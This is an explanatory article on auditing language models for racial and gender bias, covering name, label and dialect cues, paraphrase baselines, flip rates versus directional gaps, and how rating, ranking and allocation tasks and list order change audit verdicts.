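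For each request, the researchers took the model's average answer with a cue and subtracted its average answer without one. They then measured how closely these shifts correlated between cues across all the requests, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The Black and white versions of the same cue correlated at about 0.98, while different cues for the same group correlated at only about 0.66. The type of cue therefore influenced the pattern of answers more than the race it signalled.

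The models could have treated the groups unequally despite the correlation of 0.98, because a correlation ignores any constant difference. If a model recommended exactly $2,000 less for every request under a Black name, the two lists of recommendations would correlate perfectly and the gap would be −$2,000. Conversely, two cues could produce the same average gap while affecting quite different requests.

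The correlations of 0.66 and 0.99 are also not entirely comparable. Every list is calculated by subtracting the same no-cue answers, so random error in those answers is shared across the lists and raises the correlations. Averaging over many names removes much of the remaining error from the name results, but each request has only one dialect version. That probably contributes to dialect's low correlation with the other cues, about 0.49. Dialect also lowers only the 0.66, because the study has no white dialect to compare with. Still, names and explicit labels correlated at about 0.84, well below the 0.99 between Black and white names.

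The study measures average gaps separately, by dividing the Black average by the white average. In the legal requests, users describe how someone has treated them and ask whether it was illegal. GPT-5.2's ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024 depending on the cue, so some cues led to fewer yes answers for Black users than for white users, and others led to more. Roughly a third of all answers were yes, so the difference was only about one percentage point in either direction. Even so, an auditor using a single cue would report bias against Black users or in their favour depending on which cue they chose.

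The direction reversed in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, but with samples this large, even tiny differences can count as reversals. A reversal required only that two cues have ratios on opposite sides of 1 and confidence intervals that did not overlap. Llama's legal advice counts as a reversal although its ratios run from 0.950 to 1.000 after rounding. Most readers would call that a gap against Black users that some cues fail to reveal. It may be more useful to know that 32.4 percent of the single-cue results went against the direction that most cues indicated for the same model and task.

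One reason for the disagreement is that models often do not connect a cue with a race. The researchers asked each model to guess the user's race from the prompt. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3 percent of the explicit Black labels, between 8.6 and 35.6 percent of the Black names depending on the list, 9.7 percent of the dialect prompts, and less than 1 percent of the earlier conversations with Black users. A guess made on request is only indirect evidence of what influences other answers, but an audit that uses past conversations and finds no racial gap may never have signalled race to the model.

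The model's guess about the user's race also predicted larger differences than the cue did. For the same salary request, GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,240 more when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed white. It recommended about $240 more when given a Black cue than when given a white one. However, explicit labels probably account for most of this model's "Black" guesses, so the $1,240 difference partly reflects a comparison of labels with subtler cues.

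The other reason is that each cue adds different text to the prompt. A name adds a few words. An earlier conversation lengthens the average prompt from 42 words to between 182 and 288, raises its reading level by about five school grades and introduces another topic. One of the conversations with a Black man begins with a question about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power. A model might reasonably infer something about the user's income from that question, regardless of what it infers about the user's race.

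### Dialect

Dialect is the hardest cue to interpret because it changes the request itself. Hofmann and colleagues used it to produce some of the best-known evidence of hidden racial bias in language models, published in *Nature* in 2024. They adapted the matched-guise technique from linguistics. In the original version, one person makes recordings in two languages or dialects, and listeners rate the speakers, believing they are different people. Any difference in the ratings must come from the way of speaking.

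Gupta's *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* describes a study that paired over 2,000 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. The models described each writer with adjectives that people had rated from −2 (least favourable) to +2 (most favourable). GPT-3.5's adjectives for writers of African American English averaged about −1.2. When the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, the average was about +1.3. Training on human feedback had made the adjectives for explicitly mentioned Black people much more favourable but had barely changed those for writers of African American English.

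The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard. In a hypothetical murder case, the models on average chose a death sentence over life imprisonment for about 28 percent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 23 percent of those who wrote in standard English.

The models could have been responding to race, or to informal and non-standard writing by anyone. The two are hard to separate in one of the pairs, where the original tweet is a single run of words that starts "Why you trippin". The standard version changes the slang and grammar, but it also adds a question mark, a full stop and a comma. A model that penalizes missing punctuation would rate the first writer lower whatever their race.

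Hofmann and colleagues included controls meant to separate the effect of dialect from that of non-standard grammar. Such a control adds a third version of the text that is equally non-standard but not associated with Black speakers, such as one in Appalachian English. If a model penalises both dialects equally, non-standard grammar is enough to explain the penalty. A larger penalty for African American English suggests that the model is responding to something more specific than non-standard grammar. The comparison is imperfect because a white dialect carries its own signals of region and class. An auditor also needs to know how much harmless rewording changes the model's answers.

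Tonneau and colleagues kept the two versions closer together by having a model translate each request literally into African American English with the punctuation unchanged. A native speaker checked all 546 translated pieces and corrected two. OLMo2 still recommended salaries about 8 percent lower for requests in African American English, yet it never answered "Black" when asked to guess the writer's race. The wording seems to have produced the gap without the model explicitly identifying the writer's race.

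Results for later models are mixed. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) examines a Dutch street language that young people of several ethnic backgrounds use. In a test of how models pair words with names, larger and newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most stereotypical pairings, and Qwen3-30B made very few. Explicitly naming the language varieties and ethnic groups strengthened the effect, whereas GPT-3.5 was far more favourable when race was explicit. But these pairings may only reflect who tends to use the words, and the test does not show that a model would treat those people worse.

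In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a benchmark that implies a person's group through typical characteristics, three closed models had bias scores near zero. They also answered nearly every question correctly, so there were few errors in which bias could appear.

### Whether race can be isolated

The dispute Leavitt describes, over whether the traits people associate with a race are part of it, also applies to class. In *Signaling Class*, Gaddis treats class signals as a flaw that puts the validity of thousands of experiments in question. Sen and Wasow (2016) instead describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a composite of many elements. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann also treats class associations as part of race. On this view, an employer who assumes that Lakisha grew up poor is discriminating by race, and an experiment that removes the assumption leaves out part of the discrimination it is meant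 to measure.

Crabtree and colleagues describe both positions without choosing between them. They note that matching names on class isolates the effect of race only if perceiving someone as Black does not itself cause people to assume a lower class. If it does, race affects the decision partly through perceived class, and controlling for class removes that part of the effect from the estimate.

In a hypothetical audit of rental applications, a model scores Black applicants six points lower when the applications use ordinary, racially distinctive names and don't mention income. The gap shrinks to two points when every application states the same high income. One auditor reports two points of racial bias and four of class bias. Another reports six points of racial bias, four of which come from the model's assumptions about income. The auditors disagree only about whether to call those four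 points racial bias.

Leavitt's advice, to say which effect is wanted, avoids much of this disagreement. The question then determines what to hold constant.

| Question | Hold constant | Allow to vary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model react to race when class is the same? | The application and the class that the names suggest | The race that the names suggest | Class-matched names may signal race weakly |
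| Do applicants with distinctively Black names fare worse? | Everything except the name | Whatever the name conveys | The gap has no single identifiable cause |
| Do Black users as a group get worse answers? | The need behind the request | Names, dialects and histories, in the proportions found among real users | Requires data on how people actually write |

Most name audits address the second question, but readers can easily mistake their results for an answer to the third. Gaddis found that only 18.9 percent of Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers gave more often than white mothers did. The names Black mothers chose most often included Anthony, Ashley, Joshua and Kayla, which white mothers also chose. If a model took five points off for distinctively Black names and ignored every other sign of race, these children would lose about 0.9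 points on average.

A model already in use is best audited with the information it receives in practice. If a landlord's software always receives the applicant's income, the audit should state the income too, and the relevant gap in the rental example is −2. If the software receives only a name and a short message, the audit should leave the income out, because applicants will face the six-point gap.

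## Sensitivity to any change of wording

Even a cue that conveyed only race or gender would change the text of the prompt, and language models often change their answers when the text changes in ways that should not matter. If an auditor swaps "he" for "she" and gets a different answer, the model may be reacting to gender, or almost any edit might have changed its answer.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities against each other. They took 919 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. All were diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender is clinically irrelevant. When they swapped every gendered word, a small model (8 billion parameters) derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 percent of the questions. When they instead had another model reword one sentence in each original question, leaving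 gender alone, the answer changed on 14.1 percent.

That difference is well within chance (p = 0.27). On its own, the 14.9 percent would have suggested serious gender bias. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed fewer answers overall, but the gender swap changed 7.4 percent of answers and rewording only 6.0 percent (p = 0.04), so the model may have reacted slightly to gender itself.

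### Random variation

Some answers change even when the same prompt is run again. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave six models the same sixteen invented patient files and recorded decisions such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. Between two runs of the same prompt, 2.5 percent of decisions differed for the most consistent model and 23.7 percent for the least consistent. Those two models are almost the same size, so an auditor can't infer the figure from a model's size.

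Setting the temperature to zero removed this run-to-run variation in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but it does not remove sensitivity to wording. A model at temperature zero can consistently give one answer to "the patient reports pain" and a different one to "the patient complains of pain".

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku changed 10.57 percent of its assessments when the cue changed, against a baseline of zero for random variation, and classes the model as deterministic but biased. The zero baseline rules out randomness as the cause, but not a general sensitivity to edits. DeepSeek-R1 changed a similar share of its assessments, 10.88 percent, but its baseline was 9.00 percent, so randomness could account for most of those changes.

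Rewording a prompt adds to the random variation in a model's answers. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), at least one answer changed on 6.3 percent of items across three identical calls, and on 10.5 percent across three equivalent wordings. The models' overall ranking for bias stayed mostly the same. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) found larger effects across 22 ways of constructing the prompt. These differences in construction changed the ranking of the models even after the researchers averaged over repeated runs.

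Auditors can also introduce differences in wording by accident. In a four-file pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, one decision, whether to be cautious with controlled substances, changed in three files when the patient was changed to a Black woman on Medicaid. The researchers then noticed that the prompt for the reference patient contained extra text explaining that the cases were invented, which they had added after the model declined the first version. They discarded the result because the prompts differed in more than the patient.

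### How the paraphrase baseline works

Yang and colleagues treat every change of cue as a compound treatment, meaning an edit that changes other features of the text along with the intended attribute. They estimate the effect of those other features with a paraphrase baseline, which is how much the output changes after a harmless rewording of similar size.

The first step is to match the size of the rewording to that of the gender swap. GPT-5.2 rewords the original prompt, changing the same share of tokens as the swap, to within half a percentage point. If it misses the target, it receives the error and tries again, up to 50 times. Bigger rewordings flip more answers. When Llama 3.1 8B had to say whether patients could manage at home, its flip rate rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of reworded tokens rose from 5 to 60 percent. So a gender swap that changes 3 percent of the tokens would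 look harmless beside a paraphrase that changes 20 percent.

They then measure how far each edit moves the model's probabilities. Let P(k) be the probability of answer k for the original prompt, Q(k) its probability for the edited prompt, and M(k) the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

where the sums run over the possible answers. It is 0 if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged and 1 if the two versions have no possible answer in common.

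Unlike a flip rate, the divergence also reflects changes that leave the most likely answer the same. If an edit lowers the probability of yes from 95 to 85 percent, the most likely answer is still yes, but the divergence is about 0.021. A fall from 52 to 48 percent flips the answer, yet the divergence is only about 0.001.

The last step is a paired test. For each prompt, the researchers subtract the divergence that the paraphrase caused from the divergence that the gender swap caused. If the average difference is clearly above zero, the swap affects the model more than an ordinary edit of the same size does.

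One check of the procedure used questions with known answers. When the two Llama 3.1 models were asked whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender flipped 87 percent of the smaller model's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's, far more than a paraphrase did. Making the patient one year older had almost no effect on answers to the same question, as it should.

The method needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial providers do not release. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also has no direction, so a fall from 95 to 85 percent and a rise from 85 to 95 percent give the same value.

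### Flips and directional gaps

An audit of discrimination usually needs that direction. Suppose an auditor submits N pairs of prompts that ask for a yes-or-no decision. In b pairs the answer changes in favour of the Black-cued version, and in c pairs it changes in favour of the white-cued version. Then

flip rate = (b + c)/N

group gap = (b − c)/N

If a model is tested on 1,000 pairs of loan applications and flips 100 in each direction, its flip rate is 20 percent and its gap is zero. Its decisions are unreliable, but neither group gets fewer loans. If another model flips 50 of the pairs, 5 in favour of Black applicants and 45 in favour of white applicants, its flip rate is 5 percent and its gap is −4 points. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would happen about four times in a billion. An auditor who ranked the two models by flip rate would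 wrongly pick the first as the discriminatory one.

Bellibatlu and colleagues show why flip rates are poor at detecting small gaps. For a yes-or-no decision that a model makes partly at random,

expected flip rate = average rerun rate under the two cues + (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of yes under each cue and the rerun rate is how often two runs of an identical prompt disagree. Suppose a model prescribes an opioid to 50 percent of patients with one cue and 60 percent with the other, in a case where each decision is random. Reruns alone would produce flips in 49 percent of pairs. The ten-point gap raises that to 50 percent, which few audits would notice, though a ten-point difference in treatment would matter a great deal to patients. A flip rate no higher than the baseline therefore does not show that a model is fair. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing b against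 c instead, for example with McNemar's test.

The MedQA result needs the same caution. Yang and colleagues counted changed diagnoses, and a change doesn't in itself favour men or women. The 14.9 percent that changed may or may not include a pattern of worse diagnoses for one gender.

### The triage questions in MedPerturb

Some published findings already look different when compared with a paraphrase baseline. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) edited patient descriptions by swapping or removing gender, adding hesitant phrases such as "sort of", or adding expressive ones such as "wow" and "really". Four models and a group of medical students then judged whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test or referral. The researchers concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than they did the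 students.

Yang and colleagues repeated the model part of the experiment on 100 cases, replacing the original four models with two Llama 3.1 models. Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. After correction for multiple tests, only five showed a larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved the expressive style on the smaller model, and none of the 60 tests on gender was significant.

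The 120 tests are less evidence than they appear to be, because they apply five measures to the same answers in only 24 comparisons. Two of those comparisons produced all five positive tests. The choice of baseline mattered a lot. When the researchers compared the edits only with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, 14 of the 24 comparisons were significant, including two of the three gender-swap comparisons on the larger model. Twelve of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Some of that drop may be due to the two analyses using different statistical tests.

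The original comparison with humans has another weakness. Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability with mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer to one version of a case helps predict the answer to the other. This depends on how varied the answers are. A model that answers yes to 99 cases out of 100 and never changes an answer has mutual information of about 0.06, using natural logarithms. A person who answers yes to half the cases and changes one answer in ten scores about 0.37. The model therefore looks less stable, even though its answers never changed. The models in the original study gave very lopsided answers, recommending tests for nearly everyone and home care for almost no one, so their low scores may be poor evidence of sensitivity to gender or style.

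### Loans, visas and parole

DiscrimEval is a harder case for the paraphrase baseline because the original study found an effect in a particular direction. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions affecting a person, such as whether to grant a loan, a visa or parole. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, and put the resulting 9,450 questions to Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model.

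One audit of Claude 2.0 compared each group with a 60-year-old white man on a scale of log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the model answers yes. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and adding 1 to the log-odds raises the probability to 73 percent. The model favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured older people. When names replaced the explicit labels, the racial effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

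Tamkin and colleagues tested the effect of wording by rewriting their questions in six other styles, including a formal list, an emotional plea and a sloppy message with typing errors. The size of the effects changed but their direction did not. This makes it unlikely that the effects came from one awkward phrase, though the group labels stayed the same in every version.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two faulty questions, one about blocking a caller and one about permanently suspending an account, for which a "yes" is bad for the person. A signed score counts these answers backwards, but two questions out of 70 would normally change the average only slightly.

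Yang and colleagues ran the 70 scenarios on their two Llama models and compared 14 groups with the same 60-year-old white man. The raw effects resembled those in Claude 2.0. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a yes answer by 1.00 on average. But none of the 14 changes of group shifted either model's answers significantly more than a paraphrase did. The researchers note that they tested different models, so this does not contradict the original result for Claude.

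It may not contradict a directional effect in the Llama models either, because the tests compared only the size of the changes. Suppose every answer starts at 50 percent, and mentioning that the applicant is Black raises the log-odds by 1 in all 70 scenarios, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest. The divergence is the same in every case, so the test finds no difference between the two edits. But the average shift is +1 for race and zero for the paraphrase, and most people would call a steady preference for one group discrimination.

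Yang and colleagues chose unsigned tests because each group differs from a single reference profile and has no natural opposite edit. An auditor could still subtract the paraphrase's average shift from the group's average shift and test the difference. Until someone does, the finding of none out of 14 shows only that the labels did not detectably move the answers further than rewording did. The labels may still have moved the answers more consistently in one direction than rewording did.

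### Professors and nurses

Yang and colleagues found a clear effect when they did test for direction, using a set of biographies from Bias in Bios. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked two Qwen3 models from Alibaba which profession each person had. They then swapped the gendered words and recorded the change in the log-odds of "professor", coding a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1. If the models were reacting only to edits in general, the coded changes should have averaged about zero.

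Changing a biography's subject to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. The effect is very unlikely to be chance (p far below 10⁻²⁰), and its estimated size was similar against both baselines. But the answers rarely changed. For the larger model, the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher after a gender swap than after a paraphrase.

The shift of half a unit in log-odds usually barely changed the models' probabilities, because their log-odds were typically at least 15 from zero, which corresponds to near certainty. The effect could be substantial for ambiguous biographies. If the probability of professor were 50 percent, the same shift would lower it to 38 percent.

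The experiment shows that some bias can remain after an audit is compared with a paraphrase baseline. Whether to call that bias discrimination is a separate question. The model had to guess a fact, and outside this balanced sample most nurses are women, so a person guessing would probably use gender too.

### Pain treatment

Research on pain treatment shows both sensitivity to wording and neglect of direction. In 2021 Logé and colleagues published Q-Pain, a set of 50 clinical cases, and reported that the 2019 model GPT-2 was more likely to refuse pain relief to some groups, especially Asian men, than to others. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment. Of 28 comparisons between pairs of groups, five were significant after correction, and in four of those five a paraphrase of similar size also had a significant effect.

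They read this as a sign that the apparent racial bias was largely general sensitivity to the prompt. That is plausible for a model as erratic as GPT-2, but two significant effects can differ in size, and this part of the analysis did not test the difference between them. In a directional test comparing Black with white and Asian with white, neither effect exceeded the paraphrase baseline in the expected direction. Two Qwen3 models showed no significant effect either.

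Wording effects do not always cancel out. In all 28 GPT-2 comparisons, rewording alone shifted the average probability of refusal by a statistically significant amount at the usual 5 percent level. So although a directional gap is better evidence than a flip rate, it too needs a comparison with harmless edits if the two groups' prompts differ in wording.

Young and Matthews tested more recent models on the same 50 cases. Changing the patient altered the answer only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt did, by half a percentage point in the median case and 4.2 points at most. These flip rates suggest that the models barely reacted to the patient's identity, and they would not have revealed the six differences that survived correction within a single model. All six favoured Black patients. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage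 points more often than to white men. None of the six differences survived correction across the whole study, so they are at most a hint.

### Choosing a fair comparison

A paraphrase is a good baseline only if it preserves the meaning, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case can guarantee this. One of their paraphrases changes a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache". Some readers would think the second ache is worse, and a model that then recommended a clinic visit would be responding sensibly to a symptom. Such changes raise the baseline and make a real reaction to gender harder to detect.

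Long edits are harder to match with paraphrases that change as much text. The researchers closely matched 98 percent of the gender edits in MedPerturb, but only 22 percent of the edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, nearly all of which were style edits. The paraphrases that missed their targets changed too little, which made the test slightly easier to pass for the expressive style edit, the only edit with a significant effect.

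Adding a sentence to the prompt avoids rewording the symptoms, but the sentence has to be irrelevant to the decision. For MedPerturb, Yang and colleagues used "A family member came with me to the appointment," which might well matter to a doctor deciding whether someone can manage at home. Gender had no significant effect beyond this baseline either, so the choice of sentence made little difference to the main conclusion.

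Other researchers insert a neutral word where the group label would go. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) compares "White" and "Black" with "standing" in the same position on a selection task. Averaged over five models, the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black" and fell by 0.008 with "standing". Adding a word evidently did not by itself cause the increases. However, a single neutral word provides only a limited comparison, and the result concerns accuracy, not which group the model favours.

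The verdict can depend heavily on the placebo. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, studied ColBERTv2, a search model that scores a document by finding the best match in it for each token of the query and adding up the matches. With a query such as "Who is an experienced doctor?", changing the name in a professional profile changes the profile's score. Kong compared name swaps with other substitutions:

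| What changed in the profile | Average change in score, as a share of the score |
|---|---|
| A person's name | 11.4% |
| A number | 1.5% |
| An invented string of letters | 13.7% |

Names look very influential compared with numbers, but ordinary compared with invented strings. Neither placebo is ideal, because a number plays a different role in the sentence and an invented string may not look like a name. Swapping two names associated with the same race would be a closer match, since it changes the spelling and tokens but not the racial signal. Kong also used only five pairs of substitutions of each type and concluded that the results establish neither identity-specific bias nor its absence.

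A non-demographic edit is not always a placebo. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports average flip rates across eleven models of 5.8 percent for edits to someone's authority, 5.0 percent for edits to the framing and 2.2 percent for demographic edits, and concludes that authority and framing bias are the larger problems. But an analyst's credentials can be a legitimate reason to trust a recommendation, so a model that responds to them is not necessarily oversensitive to wording. The flip rates also do not show which groups gained or lost.

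Even with an ideal placebo, the re-analyses of MedPerturb (100 cases) and DiscrimEval (70 cases) could easily have missed a modest effect of gender or race, because they had so few cases and applied strict corrections for multiple tests. Young and Matthews' pain ratings are stronger evidence, because on the Q-Pain cases every difference between a patient group and white men was reliably smaller than about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale.

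An and Rudinger's point that a technical cause does not undo the harm was about tokenization, but it also applies to sensitivity to wording. If a model rejects Jamal's loan application but would have accepted the same application from Greg, Jamal lost the loan because of his name, even if changing a verb in the application would also have changed the decision.

The right remedy still depends on the cause. If the model consistently favours white names, hiding applicants' names would remove that source of the gap. If it reacts to every small edit, hiding names would stop them from affecting decisions, but other differences in wording, such as the choice of verb, could still lead the model to deny someone a loan.

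## Rating, ranking and recognizing the test

An auditor also has to decide whether the model should score the applications one at a time, choose between two, rank several or divide money among them. Audits of the same models have reached opposite conclusions, and the choice of task may be one reason.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compares eight earlier audits, most of them about hiring. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues and Tamkin and colleagues found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities. An and colleagues (2024), Armstrong and colleagues (2024), Lippens (2024) and Salinas and colleagues (2025) found the reverse, partly with the same models. The other two audits had mixed results. In one, which used about 361,000 invented résumés and is described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. In the other, Nghiem and colleagues (2024)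 found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women's names when choosing among job candidates, but proposed lower salaries for women when asked about one candidate at a time.

Lukk argues that an audit's format can produce this kind of disagreement. That is plausible for Nghiem and colleagues' results, since they used the same two models throughout. But format can't explain all of the disagreement, because the six audits that found a clear direction all showed the model one candidate at a time and still split two against four. Those audits also differed in their models, names, applications and scoring.

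Salaries and choices may diverge because women earn less than men on average, so a model that tries to predict pay could propose a lower salary for a woman whom it would also pick for the job. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models judge male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent, while the recommended jobs were only slightly more likely to be in management for men. Part of the salary gap came from descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up that used the same words for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

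Measured bias can also depend on whether models compare candidates side by side or judge them individually. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, presented 22 models with pairs of résumés, one with a male name and one with a female name, then repeated each pair with the names swapped. The models chose the candidate with the female name more often, but came close to parity when they judged résumés individually, as Rozado (2026) recounts.

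### Requests for financial help

Lukk's benchmark varies the task while keeping the models and the applicants the same. Its 600 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education are modelled on real GoFundMe fundraising campaigns. In one rent appeal, the writer has no working car, has lost most of their shifts and is two months behind. The cause is a car accident, neglected engine trouble or a drink-driving crash, depending on the version, and one version gives no cause. Names signal whether the writer is white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and male or female. Lukk chose 40 names that people had rated about equally for competence and hard work.

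Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among the same groups. Some prompts were transparent, with identical appeals under different names. Others were disguised, with a different story for each name. A disguised prompt on its own cannot separate race from story, so Lukk rotated them across sets of four prompts:

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
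|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Every group appears once with each story and once in each position, so averaging over the four prompts evens out differences in the stories' appeal and any advantage of being listed early.

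When the models rated appeals one at a time, they favoured all three minority groups over white claimants, by 0.09 points for Black claimants (equivalent to one extra point in every eleven ratings), 0.06 for Hispanic claimants and 0.05 for Asian claimants. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind white claimants, equivalent to losing one place in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, with a confidence interval that just included zero, and Black claimants were level with white claimants.

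The direction therefore reversed clearly only for Asian claimants. Black claimants had the largest advantage in the ratings, which disappeared in the rankings but did not become a penalty. All these effects are small. Across the benchmark, the models' average demographic effects were between 0.03 and 0.08 standard deviations.

When dividing money in transparent prompts that varied race, gender or both, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. Grok 4.20, the main exception, split the money equally in only about a third of the transparent prompts that varied race. In disguised prompts, the median model split the money equally only 2 percent of the time when race varied and 28 percent when gender varied. The average racial gap was $36 in transparent prompts and $121 in disguised ones, and the gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

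Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate the disparities models produce when the comparison is less obvious. The equal splits do show that this kind of transparent test reveals almost nothing about most models. But the rise from $36 to $121 is weaker evidence of hidden bias than it looks, because both figures are averages of absolute gaps. A $100 gap counts the same whether it favours Black claimants or disadvantages them.

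The average absolute gap is above zero even for an unbiased model, as long as its answers vary. If a model gives four people $2,500 each, the gap is exactly zero. In a disguised prompt the amounts differ, and some of the difference will fall between groups by chance. Each model was given 120 disguised prompts about race. If its amounts varied with a standard deviation of $1,000 for reasons unrelated to race, chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of more than $100 between two groups. A placebo contrast, such as disguised prompts in which all four names are white, would have shown how much of the $121 was due to chance, but the benchmark does not include one.

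The reason people needed money mattered much more than their names. On average, the models gave $469 more to people whose trouble had an outside cause than to those who had caused it themselves, and a further $691 less to people with a stigmatized cause such as drinking. The gap between outside and self-inflicted causes also depended on the instructions. In a smaller set of disguised prompts, its median was $165 when the instruction was only about "funding priority" and $381 when it was about who was "most deserving of support".

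### Jobs, loans and emergency patients

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran ran a similar test on hiring, lending and medical triage to find out whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. For each kind of decision, they combined twelve invented files with each of Lukk's 40 names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated single files from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked files in groups of four. Including some additional tests, the study used 40,726 requests.

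The researchers planned 36 comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men, for three kinds of decision and three tasks. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The main estimates for Black applicants, where a positive number means that they did better than white applicants, were:

| Task | Gap | 95 percent confidence interval |
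|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Rating, lending | +0.045 points | +0.016 to +0.074 |
| Rating, triage | +0.003 points | −0.015 to +0.021 |
| Yes or no, hiring | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking, hiring (disguised) | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The intervals in the table are uncorrected, and those for ratings in hiring and lending exclude zero. Both estimates have the same sign as Lukk's and are about half the size. A small advantage for Black applicants in one-at-a-time ratings is therefore still plausible, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge.

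The evidence against a ranking penalty is narrower than "none of 36" suggests. The original hiring sample was too small to rule out a penalty of the size Lukk reported, so the researchers added 600 groups of applications. With those, an equivalence test excluded any gap between Black and white applicants larger than 0.052 positions. The study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could easily have missed a penalty of the size Lukk reported.

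Even in hiring, the two studies are not exactly comparable. Lukk found a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants. The extra hiring data rule out a penalty of that size for Black applicants, but nobody had reported one. The data do not settle whether models rank Asian applicants slightly lower.

The rankings also differed in how closely matched the competitors were. Vohra and Ravikiran made their disguised groups from files of four quality levels, so a faint racial preference would rarely outweigh the difference in merit. Lukk's stories were meant to be roughly interchangeable, so a faint preference could decide the order more often. In addition, only Vohra and Ravikiran's later study allowed ties. This probably matters less in disguised groups, where models almost never tried to give a tie in either study.

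When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's appeals on their five models, both effects reappeared in the same direction. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than white claimants, and Black claimants' ratings were 0.193 points higher, but neither result was distinguishable from zero. This hints that something about the aid requests produces the pattern, though the two studies together do not establish it.

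The order of the list had an effect at least as large as that of any demographic group. In a disguised ranking, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. An audit that always listed the white applicant first could mistake this advantage for racial bias, and the advantage would be larger than the penalty Lukk reported.

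### Forced choices between equals

Position matters most when the candidates are identical. Suppose a model picks the first of two identical applicants 70 percent of the time, regardless of their names. If the auditor always lists the white applicant first, white applicants are chosen 70 percent of the time and Black applicants 30 percent, a gap of 40 points. Showing every pair in both orders reduces the gap to zero.

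Vohra and Ravikiran left out a forced ranking of identical applications because they thought it would be arbitrary apart from the effect of position. That is true if the model has no preference between the names. If it has a slight preference, a forced choice can reveal it, as long as the auditor balances the order of the applications.

*Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (Baldwin, 2025) uses a forced choice of this kind. A teacher asks the model which of two students should win a maths award. The prompt lists 20 questions from a national test for fourth-graders, each student's answers and the two total scores, which are always equal. One student has a name such as Mary or Susan and the other a name such as Latoya or Lakisha.

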